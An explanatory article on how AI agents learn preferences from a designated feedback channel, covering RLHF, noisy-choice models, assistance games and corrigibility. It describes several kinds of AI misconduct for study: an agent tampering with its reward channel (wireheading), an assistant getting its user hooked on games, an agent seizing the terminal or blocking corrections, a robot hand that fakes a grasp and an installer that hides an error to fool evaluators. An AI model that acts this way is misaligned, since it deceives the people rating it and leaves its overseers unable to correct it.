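# Learning human preferences from a designated feedback channel, and how the channel can be manipulated

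## What a feedback channel is

A feedback channel is an input that designers choose in advance as an AI agent's source of information about what people want. Examples include a typed terminal, a reward button and a rating form. The subject belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. Learning through a channel is attractive because an input device is easy to specify, while nobody has managed to write down human preferences in full. However, a capable agent may be able to influence what the channel carries, and may have reasons to do so.

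A grower types "keep the tomatoes alive through the frost, and go easy on the gas" into a terminal. An agent that runs the greenhouse heaters, orders supplies and sends email for the grower acts on the message. The grower is the *sender*. The *signal* is what the agent receives, which may differ from what the grower typed or meant. The agent also takes in thermometer readings and gas prices, but by design only the terminal counts as a source of goals. The essay *is alignment reducible to becoming more coherent* discusses a larger version of this set-up, suggested by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in which the agent obeys one terminal by learning the preferences that people express through it.

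### Agents, histories and rewards

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions based on what it has observed. An *action* is anything it can do to the world, such as switching on a heater. An *observation* is anything it receives from the world, including the lines the grower types. Formal work usually divides time into steps. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent sends one action to its environment at each step and receives one observation in return. The *history* is the full record of this exchange up to a given time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same scheme but allows a numerical reward to arrive with the observation. The terminal fits both versions, since the grower can type sentences or scores.

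A *policy* is the agent's rule for assigning a probability to each available action, given the situation or the history so far. "Heat whenever the thermometer falls below 5 °C" is a policy. A *reward function* assigns a number to states or histories, and designers train or build the agent to make that number large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70 °F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat at first switches the heater on and off more or less at random, and over many trials settles on heating when the room is cold.

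A *utility function* ranks whole outcomes or histories by how much someone wants them. The grower's might rank every winter in which the tomatoes survive above every winter in which they die, whatever the gas bill. One utility function is the sum of the rewards along a history, usually with less weight on later ones. Wyeth and Hutter start from that weighted sum and show how to replace it with a much wider class of utility functions. They do this partly for safety, because an agent built only to maximise incoming reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

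Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so they compare actions by *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. *Belief updating* means revising those probabilities after an observation. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to one.

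A made-up example shows the two working together. Suppose the agent thinks the grower is equally likely to care mostly about the crop or mostly about the bill. Heating tonight is worth +10 to a crop-minded grower and −15 to a bill-minded one, and leaving the heater off is worth 0 to either. The expected value of heating is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so the heater stays off. Now the grower types "it's cold in there tonight". If a crop-minded grower would type this with probability 0.8 and a bill-minded one with probability 0.2, the probability of "crop-minded" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected value of heating is now 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so the heater goes on. The remark changed the agent's behaviour, though it wasn't a command, because of the 0.8 and the 0.2. Those figures come from the agent's model of the grower, which could be wrong.

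### From preference to estimate

Between what the grower wants and what the agent concludes there is a chain:

the sender's preferences → the message → the signal → the agent's estimate of the preferences

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) formalises the middle of this chain. The agent can submit a query at each step, and a feedback provider answers with the true feedback, D. The agent receives only c(S, K, D), where S is the state of the world, K is the query, and c is a "corruption function" that represents whatever may have altered the answer on the way. In the paper's main example, an automated personal assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences before any manipulation. The corruption function is the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports, and it depends on the user's state of mind and on biases in the information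 the user has.

That single function covers both a misled user and a broken wire. For the terminal, it helps to treat these separately because they need different remedies. Locking the cable, for example, doesn't help a grower who has been looking at the wrong thermometer.

Errors **between preference and message** are ordinary human ones. The grower mistypes a temperature, forgets the seedlings in the back room, or asks for heat that the plants do not need. The agent can interfere at this stage by influencing the grower. It could email photographs of the one healthy row to get an approving message, or it could change the grower's preferences. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games, which raises the ratings because the user's wishes become easier to predict and therefore to satisfy.

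**Between message and signal**, faulty equipment or the wrong user can corrupt feedback. A dropped word can turn "don't heat" into "heat", a stranger can sit down and type, or an agent with access to the computer can write its own lines into the input. In one of the REALab platform's simulated rooms, the agent's reward is stored as the physical distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the reading by pushing a block. Gaining a high signal by interfering with its source, without doing what the signal was meant to reward, is called *wireheading*. It is hard to guard against because, as *Stable Pointers to Value II* observes, people in charge of a reward button would have to recognise any attempt to meddle with the hardware, take over the button or manipulate them.

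The agent has to interpret the signal to form an estimate. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats this as translating a raw measurement, such as a click, a slider position or a sentence, into the behaviour that the feedback is about and a value for that behaviour. Translating a slider position can be trivial. A simple translator for language might be a sentiment classifier that outputs −1, 0 or +1, which would lose nearly everything in "go easy on the gas". The agent can also influence this step without interfering with the sender or the transmission of messages. If it selects which behaviours the sender judges, it can show the grower only the nights that went well. It can then end up with a flattering estimate even though every message was sincere and arrived intact.

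Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward, leaves most of this out. It assumes the reward the agent observes is always the true one, which Kumar and colleagues call the secure feedback assumption. They accept that this is reasonable for many current systems, such as simulations that compute the reward outside the simulated world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain when it stops being reasonable by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so nothing he does in the game can affect him or his equipment. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and has no well-defined input and output channels. The greenhouse agent's terminal is a machine plugged into a wall in a building the agent helps to run, although a designer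 may draw the agent like Alexei, with one arrow coming in from the terminal and another going out to the heaters.

### What different channels can carry

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes each kind of feedback by its *choice set*, the options the sender picks from, and a rule that links each option to some behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a rating, they are the numbers on a fixed scale, applied to a single behaviour. In a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the sender could perform. The sender can express only what fits one of the options, and a single choice between two options carries at most one bit of information.

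Typed language has by far the largest choice set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it versatile because a sentence can state a preference or propose a specific change, at any level of detail or abstraction. A sentence can also give a reason. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the example of a person objecting to a joke by writing that humour should not target particular professions. A model can generalise from that one explanation, whereas it would need many cases to learn the same thing from low scores. But the agent has to interpret what the person writes. "Go easy on the gas" contains no figure, so the agent has to work out how much gas a tomato plant is worth.

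A reward button avoids the ambiguity of words. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert describes, people scored an agent's actions one after another while a model learned to predict the scores. But a press doesn't show what it is rewarding. If the grower presses the button at nine in the morning, the cause might be the warm greenhouse, a cheap delivery or a pleasant email that has just come in. A press also can't show what would have been better. Where the button or form accepts a range of numbers, people use the numbers inconsistently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as a reason for asking people to compare two outputs, and *RLHF Deciphered* adds that ratings given one at a time don't separate outputs of similar quality well.

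Pairwise comparison deals with both complaints. The sender sees two results side by side and picks the better one, which is much easier than producing a good result or putting a number on it. But the choice doesn't show whether either result is good by an absolute standard. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only beat the alternative, and that both may be wrong. If the agent offers two heating plans that would both kill the seedlings, the grower still has to choose one. The strength of the preference can also be lost. Some rating forms offer an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the developers reduce each rating to A or B before training on it.

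A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one particular answer, so it is clear what the user is judging. These clicks are mostly voluntary. Metz and colleagues note that an optional click tends to mark a very good or very bad reaction, so anyone interpreting it should consider how often that user clicks. The absence of clicks is harder to interpret, because a grower who never uses the buttons may be content, busy, or no longer there.

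### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most widely used method built on such channels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers apply to the language models behind chatbots. In the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers start with a model already trained to follow instructions by imitating good examples. People compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, usually a second language model altered to output a single number, which predicts what people would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because without the penalty the language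 model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and stop improving (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual one, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), with d = r(A) − r(B),

where r is the hidden quality that the reward model tries to estimate. Equal answers give 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 about 95. This is how training recovers some of the strength that a single comparison hides: if people choose A nearly every time, the formula infers a large gap. It also means, as Liu and colleagues stress, that comparisons reveal only differences. Adding 100 to the score of every answer would leave all the predicted choices exactly as they were.

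RLHF adds steps between people's preferences and the signal the model is trained on. The people giving feedback are often paid labellers following a developer's written instructions, and Lambert treats it as an open question whether their choices reflect those instructions or their own values. Their known biases include favouring longer answers and answers that agree with the user, and the finished model can learn these biases. In the last stage, the signal comes from the reward model, so no person needs to look at the answers. The reward model has to score many answers unlike any that the labellers compared.

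## Reducing value alignment to obeying one channel

The reward model in RLHF is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something that designers want but cannot write down. The greenhouse agent could have a simpler proxy, such as the area of green leaf visible to a camera. A weak agent with this goal would serve the grower well, because it can find no way to make the picture greener except watering, feeding and heating the plants. A stronger agent might discover that a plastic plant in front of the lens scores higher than real tomato plants. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measured once someone optimises for it. Testing may not reveal the problem, since the proxy can track the real goal closely until the agent is capable enough to find the exceptions.

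Designers would prefer a goal that refers to the grower's values and uses the camera only as evidence of them. An agent with that goal could consider the plastic plant and reject it because the grower doesn't want one. Demski calls this kind of reference a *stable pointer to value*. It has to direct the agent to values that nobody has spelled out, and it must not give the agent a reason to change them. The second condition rules out agents like the assistant that gets its user hooked on games.

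### Two obstacles

Cole Wyeth, who wrote the essay on obeying one terminal and co-wrote the paper with Hutter, sees two obstacles to building such a pointer.

Designers can't easily find a chosen concept inside an agent that has a rich model of the world. In a small model they write the variables themselves, so they can attach a goal to "plant health" by name. Wyeth's pessimism about larger models comes from years of work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. One such program might predict the greenhouse by simulating its atoms, and another by keeping track of plants, people and prices. Neither has a label on the part that represents the tomatoes, let alone the grower's wishes. If Wyeth is right that powerful learning needs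 a rich model, designers can't avoid this problem by keeping the model small.

The other obstacle is that "human values" may not be a well-defined concept. The grower wants warm plants and a low gas bill, but has never decided how much of one to give up for the other, and might answer differently on different days. Wyeth treats this as almost a part of the first obstacle, since a concept can be hard to find because it is poorly defined.

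### The argument for the terminal

Wyeth tries to avoid the first obstacle by making the second one worse, using the terminal that Demski suggested. The argument for the terminal has three premises.

1. Designers can pick out an input channel much more easily than they can pick out human values.
2. They can design an agent that learns the preferences expressed through the channel and acts on them.
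3. Those preferences will be incoherent, but human values were incoherent already, and for similar reasons.
4. The task that remains is therefore to turn incoherent preferences into a coherent goal.

Wyeth presents this as an idea that is incomplete or wrong, and hopes that it is mostly incomplete.

Here, preferences are *coherent* when a single utility function fits them all. Suppose the grower prefers 12 °C to 10 °C on Monday, 10 °C to 8 °C on Tuesday and, after the gas bill arrives, 8 °C to 12 °C on Wednesday. No utility function u fits all three messages, because it would need u(12) > u(10) > u(8) > u(12). The agent has to decide whether the grower made a mistake, changed their mind, or always cared about the bill and forgot it on Monday, and each explanation leads to a different setting for Thursday.

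A shared terminal can produce the same loop even if every sender is consistent. Suppose three members of a family use it. The first ranks the temperatures 12, 10, 8; the second ranks them 10, 8, 12; the third ranks them 8, 12, 10. If the agent goes by the majority on each pair, it learns that 12 beats 10, that 10 beats 8 and that 8 beats 12, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory. It is one way the terminal makes the second obstacle harder, because the agent has to resolve conflicts between people as well as inconsistencies in each person's preferences.

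Wyeth defends the third premise by pointing out that one person's values are already a composite. Family, friends, culture, governments and religions shape them, often on purpose, so other agents act through the grower long before anyone else uses the keyboard. The machine would have to work out which of these influences people endorse and combine their interests. It might do this by identifying whichever agent currently dominates, hopefully the human user, and filling in the gaps in that agent's preferences. Wyeth describes this as a kind of rationality enhancement, in which the machine helps users discover what they would want on reflection.

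The agent can cause incoherence as well as find it, though. A capable agent could search for whatever influence would make the grower easiest to please, which the grower's family didn't do. Wyeth concedes that the agent's control over the terminal makes this a particularly bad type of incoherence. Even without touching the terminal, the agent could steer what the grower seems to want. An adult trying to help a toddler may find that the right questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. An agent much more capable than the grower would be in the adult's position, so the fourth step can't be treated as a neutral calculation on data that the agent merely receives.

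### What the agent would have to locate

A programmer can easily designate a channel by its position in the agent's input. One line of code can declare that the bytes arriving at port 3 are the terminal's, and that line stays valid however much the agent's model of the world changes. No such line exists for what the grower values, so the first premise is true to that extent.

But bytes don't have preferences, so to learn the preferences expressed *through* the channel, as the second premise requires, the agent has to consider what produced the bytes. Once its model includes the keyboard, the cable and the person, there are many candidates. The message "go easy on the gas" came from the keyboard's circuitry, the grower's fingers, the grower, and perhaps a supplier's leaflet that made the grower worry about prices. Nothing in the model marks one of these causes as the sender. The designers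 wanted to avoid locating a concept inside the agent's model, but they now have to locate "whoever is expressing a wish here". If they skip that step and reward the agent for receiving the right bytes, they have built a reward maximiser, which has a reason to write the bytes itself.

The terminal does help, because the sender must be among the causes of the message. This rules out most of the agent's model, and obeying any of the remaining candidates usually leads to the same action. Obeying the keyboard has the same result as obeying the grower as long as the keyboard works. The results differ when a key sticks, or when the grower pastes in an advertisement that urges the reader to order fifty bags of fertiliser.

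A good learner might settle on the right candidate unaided. Some alignment researchers hope that many concepts are *natural abstractions*, which very different learners would arrive at because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. "The person now typing at this terminal" could plausibly be one. Language models give this hope some support, since they handle such phrases fluently, and specifying a person in words is far easier than writing a formula for one. But a model can use a phrase correctly in conversation without having its referent as a goal, and further reinforcement learning could shift the phrase's meaning inside the model towards whatever earns reward.

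The port number also applies to only one agent. If the greenhouse agent writes a helper program to manage deliveries, the helper has its own inputs, and someone must decide which one counts as the source of its goals. If the greenhouse agent passes on the grower's messages, the greenhouse agent becomes the helper's channel.

### The terminal and the person using it

Wyeth states that the agent would obey the terminal, not the user. The agent treats the terminal as having one utility function that already accounts for changes of user, so it doesn't conclude that its goal has changed when someone new sits down. It interprets conflict between the old and new users as incoherence in that function. Wyeth argues that an agent carefully designed to judge plans by the current user's utility function still wouldn't want to replace that user.

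For the greenhouse, the two kinds of obedience separate in quite ordinary situations:

| Event | Agent that serves the terminal | Agent that serves the grower |
|---|---|---|
| The grower shouts from the doorway to turn the heater off | Learns something about the grower, but receives no command | Turns the heater off |
| A neighbour types while the grower is away | Adds the message to the terminal's preferences | Needs to know whether the grower authorised it |
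| The terminal breaks | Has no new source of goals | Looks for another way to reach the grower |
| The grower sells the greenhouse, terminal included | Carries on with the new owner | Needs to know whether the grower handed over control |

The right-hand column is closer to what most people would want in the first three rows. In the last row the terminal works better, because it can pass from one holder to the next, whereas loyalty to a person requires some rule for what happens when that person retires or dies.

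### Serving a designated person

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training large AI models with the single overriding objective of empowering a designated human to guide, correct and control them. This human is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the model acts. A *corrigible* model, meaning one that is open to correction, would accept being shut down, report its own possible flaws, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. If the principal told it to maximise a company's profits, it would ask over what period and by what methods, and make sure that the principal could still change or halt the goal.

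Potham and Harms, like Wyeth, want to avoid giving the machine a full set of human values in advance. But Wyeth's agent has to turn incoherent wishes into a coherent goal, whereas a corrigible model only has to keep its principal able to overrule it. Given the messages about 12, 10 and 8 °C, the corrigible model would probably follow the latest one and point out the contradiction. Harms is wary of agents that resolve such contradictions themselves, because an agent that chooses among several ways of making a person consistent could use that choice to manipulate the person. The corrigible design reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the model still decides which contradictions to raise and how to word its questions.

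The model still has to identify the sender. Potham and Harms list several places where a model could keep its understanding of the principal: the running conversation, a written prompt, the model's trained weights, a continuously updated vector attached to its inputs, an external database, or a mixture of these. They plan to compare the options for accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation. Each option stores information about a principal, but none determines which person that information describes. A prompt that names the grower helps only if the model can tell whether the grower wrote the next message, and it would usually have to judge that from text arriving through some input. So a design meant to serve a person may still rely on a channel. Potham and Harms include ambiguous authority among the attacks they want to test, and leave teams of principals to later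 research.

Their paper is a research agenda without results. It includes a plan to train models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to test whether corrigibility persists as models grow. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

The theory has had problems as well. Harms had proposed a formula for a principal's power, which a corrigible agent would try to maximise. It took the value a person gets when their action expresses their own values and subtracted the value they get when it expresses someone else's. Harms later found that, except where the two terms cancel, the formula only subtracts the value of outcomes in which the person's action agrees with the values they actually have. An agent able to recognise that situation could therefore raise its score by making the outcome terrible. Since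 people's actions usually do agree with their values, the formula would normally reward the agent for ruining the world. Harms discarded it. The mistake doesn't refute the general approach, but it shows that "empower this person" can be as hard to state safely as "obey this terminal".

Neither design protects anyone from a principal with bad intentions. Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals and setting technical limits on certain actions that apply whatever the principal commands. Such limits are hard to reconcile with a single overriding objective unless someone enforces them from outside the model.

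In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth also explores a plan in which the machine would learn to imitate a chosen human. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is giving the model enough information about the person's surroundings that it never has to predict the outside world as well. This would require a very carefully constructed learning environment. Here, too, designers need a clean boundary between the person and everything else.

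### Wyeth's argument of May 2026

In May 2026 Wyeth returned to the terminal while looking for the "hard core" of alignment, a single technical difficulty that might explain why so many unrelated proposals fail. As a shortcut, designers might define the principal as the agent with access to a particular terminal, but this may not work because the machine could seize the terminal and become its own principal. Wyeth also doubted that "the user currently typing" would be a simple enough concept to serve as a pointer.

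The argument begins with a problem that is easy in principle, building the preferences of any chosen human into a smarter machine. Designers could scan that person's brain and run the scan on a computer, with pauses that give the copy extra time to think. They would only have to choose the right person to scan, without defining values. But brain scanning appears to be decades behind AI, so in practice designers need an intelligent machine that *learns* to share a person's preferences, quickly and without damaging them.

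The relationship between an agent and the person it serves is too complicated to specify in advance, so the agent has to learn it. Engineers can train a cat detector without defining a cat because photographs contain the information the detector needs, but no snapshot contains a person's preferences, which vary with circumstances. To learn how to serve that person, the agent has to try things and observe the results, and doing that well takes competence. A competent agent, however, can interfere with the process that corrects it. If it becomes competent before it learns to care about the person, its designers may lose their chance to fix whatever it learned wrongly.

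This weakens the second premise more than the others. The terminal determines where the grower's corrections arrive, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will still accept them later. In its first winter, the agent might learn to obey whoever is typing rather than the grower, as intended. The mistake is harmless while only the grower types, and one message would correct it. Some years later, the agent runs the building's network and can decide who reaches the keyboard, so the same mistake affects whether a correction gets through.

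Wyeth's argument leaves the third premise largely intact. It doesn't show that a terminal's preferences are incoherent in any way that a person's are not, but it does make the final step look harder. Wyeth harshly criticizes the best-known formal attempts at that step, which are assistance games that treat the person as perfectly rational or require designers to specify every departure from rationality exactly. The earlier essay had already warned that success in small models, where designers list the possible states of the world, might not carry over to agents that reason with arbitrary programs.

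The strength of the new argument depends on whether competence has to come first. Wyeth gives no equation for the trade-off between competence and safety, and says that an ideal version of the argument would have one. Language models complicate the argument because they learn a great deal from text about what people want before anyone trains them to act. Later training could attach a goal to that knowledge. But the knowledge alone doesn't make the model care about what people want, and developers still rely on feedback to shape how the model uses it.

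Wyeth considers whether designers could avoid the problem by reading the agent's internal states and correcting its plans directly, which would give them a much richer channel than typed messages. The worry is that a capable agent with the wrong goals benefits from being hard to read, so small gaps in the designers' understanding could grow. Wyeth sees more hope in limited agents that are pessimistic about actions they haven't explored. In the greenhouse, such an agent would keep away from the terminal's wiring because it had never touched it. This would protect the terminal, but the same pessimism would also keep the agent from trying a new and better way to heat the building.

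## Inferring preferences from the messages

An agent that obeys a terminal has to work out what the messages reveal about the person typing them. The standard method applies Bayes' rule to preferences. The agent starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each utility function the sender might have, and a *message model*, which gives the probability of each message under each of those utility functions. After a message m, the probability of a utility function u becomes

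P(u | m) = P(m | u) × P(u) / Σ P(m | u′) × P(u′)

The sum runs over all the candidate utility functions u′. In the example of the grower who typed "it's cold in there tonight", the message model supplied the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can't learn this model from the messages alone, because without it the messages aren't evidence for anything. Designers have to supply at least part of the model, and most of the known problems with the method come from errors in it.

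### The noisy-choice model

The most common message model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer and sometimes slip. Under this *noisy-choice* or *Boltzmann* model, the probability that a sender with utility function u picks message m is proportional to

e^(β × u(m))

Here u(m) is how much the sender values what message m would bring about, and the noise parameter β measures how reliably the sender picks the better option. At β = 0 the sender picks at random, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

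Suppose the grower can type either "heat" or "don't heat", and the agent thinks the grower is equally likely to be crop-minded or bill-minded. Heating is worth 1 more than not heating to a crop-minded grower and 1 less to a bill-minded one, and β is 1. A crop-minded grower then types "heat" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and a bill-minded one with probability 0.27. If the message is "heat", the probability of "crop-minded" becomes

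0.73 × 0.5 / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

If the grower types "heat" again the next night, 0.73 takes the place of the prior:

0.73 × 0.73 / (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27) ≈ 0.88

With β = 3, a single message would have raised the agent's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, but with β = 0 it would stay at 0.5 however many messages the agent received.

At β = 1, ten such messages in a row raise the agent's confidence to 99.995 per cent. That confidence depends on assuming that the grower's errors are independent. If the grower has been reading the same faulty thermometer for ten nights, all ten messages come from one error, but the agent counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

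People also make careless errors that don't become rarer when more is at stake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Under the same assumption in the greenhouse, a single message could raise the agent's belief from 0.5 to at most 0.95, however strongly the grower felt.

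Even this crude model of choice can work well. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and fitted a reward function to their choices. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to teach most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour. A reward function that the developers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

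In theory, too, an agent can learn everything it needs from comparisons, as long as certain assumptions hold. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reviews a result about senders who follow the noisy-choice model and see everything that happens. Given unlimited comparisons, their choices determine the value of every possible course of events, apart from a constant added to all the values. The constant does not affect which behaviour is best.

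### Assistance games

In the noisy-choice model, the sender reacts to options without thinking about who is watching. But a grower who knows that the agent is learning might choose words to teach it. *Assistance games* allow for this by treating the person and the machine as partners in one game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard version. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older practice of inferring a reward function by watching someone act.

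The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal, θ, from probabilities that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step both players see the state and act, and both earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and the person's goal. So the machine can do well only by serving a goal that it has to discover. It serves the person's wants without adopting them as its own. For example, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make coffee for the owner, without wanting any itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can play optimally using only the current state and its present beliefs about θ.

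They also showed that doing a task well can be a poor way of teaching it. In their example, a person who wants some mixture of paperclips and staples makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An agent that expects people simply to do their best at the task would misinterpret this choice.

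Typed messages and ratings fit the same framework. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. But the machine's model of the person still has to be right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a plausible model can leave the person unable to correct the machine.

In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. The robot assumes the person acts as an expert working alone would, so a block at the side has probability 1 if the goal is A and 1/2 if it is B. If the robot initially gives A probability b, seeing the person place a block at the side raises it to 2b / (1 + b). Starting from 0.3, the probability reaches only 0.46, so the robot goes on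 to build B. A block on top would only strengthen its belief in B. A person who wants A therefore has no move that would stop the robot from building B, even though the robot assumes the person never makes a mistake.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person chooses moves with the robot in mind. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that can only mean B, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where the players can match each goal to an action that signals it. But people don't always choose so carefully, and if a grower types whatever comes to mind, the agent could read a great deal into a stray word. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism along these lines, but reply that such a robot responds more readily to the person's cues, which gives the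 person more control over the outcome whether or not its model of the person is accurate.

Finding the best strategies is also hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach up to a Minecraft-like building environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for games that repeat over many rounds. In the long run, the two players earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The person may want something different in every round, but the whole sequence of wants must be fixed before play begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour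 changes what the person wants.

These games make strong assumptions about the person. They assume the person knows θ exactly, but the grower has never decided how much gas a tomato plant is worth. In the 2016 version, θ also never changes. The best pair of strategies requires the players to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is clearly infeasible in reality. Their simulations also suggest that the machine should assume a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. If it assumes no noise, it can't distinguish between the many goals that lead to the same best action, and if it treats the choices as pure noise, it learns nothing from them.

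The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) objects that people don't really have utility functions to discover. They want different things at different times, and they want things without wanting the consequences. Any program that infers their preferences needs rules for handling this, and someone has to get those rules right. The essay concludes that assistance games only move the original problem up a level. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied that moving up a level can be progress, because writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach, agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said this doesn't mean anyone knows such a rule. Russell's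 comparison also depends on being able to prove the algorithm correct. We can check a square root by squaring it, but we have no similar check for a claim about what the grower wants.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

In the noisy-choice model, every mistake is random, but people also err in consistent ways. An agent that allows for this must estimate both what the person wants and how the person gets from wanting to acting, from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second the *planner*. A planner p takes in a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The agent observes only π. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

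Take a grower who types "heat" on every cold night. All of these explanations fit:

| What the grower wants | How the grower chooses |
|---|---|
| Healthy plants | Picks the best option |
| Dead plants | Picks the worst option for getting them |
| Nothing at all | Types "heat" on cold nights regardless |
| To type "heat" on cold nights | Does whatever is most rewarding right now |

Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. In the worked example, a grower with β = −1 tends to pick the worse option, so "heat" from that grower is evidence of being bill-minded. If the agent thinks β = 1 and β = −1 are equally likely, the two readings cancel, and its belief stays at 0.5 however many messages it receives.

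Choosing the simplest explanation probably wouldn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The last two rows of the table are very simple by this measure, because a program that already contains the grower's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce them. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite, as in the second row, also takes only a few extra symbols. The sensible explanation itself is probably long, since it has to include all the person's biases. For instance, an irrelevant number people have just seen can affect how much they are willing to pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible explanation is long is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The whole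 result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is short.

Whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can deduce from behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One such assumption is that β is positive, which is enough to rule out the grower who always picks the worst option.

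The result still holds when the grower can explain their actions. An explanation such as "I only asked for heat because I misread the thermometer" is also behaviour, and the agent needs a planner to interpret it. A language model may interpret it better than a formula would, because it has learned from a lot of text in which people explain and excuse one another's mistakes. Designers who rely on this are assuming that those explanations are broadly right, and right about this grower. That seems a much better assumption than that the grower's errors are random.

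### Judging what seems to have happened

A sender with clear preferences and sound judgement can still react only to what they believe happened. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object, and people gave it good ratings. If the agent takes those ratings at face value, it infers that people want the hand to be between the camera and the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

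Another remedy is to correct the message model instead of improving what the evaluator can see. Lang and colleagues replace the value of what happened with the value the evaluator would *expect*, given what was visible. In their example, an assistant installing software can hide an error message, and an evaluator who takes the clean log as a sign of success rates it highly. An agent using the ordinary formula attributes that rating to the failed installation, while one that correctly models what the evaluator believed could attribute it to success. Sometimes, though, different preferences would produce exactly the same ratings, and then even the right message model can't determine which preferences the evaluator has.

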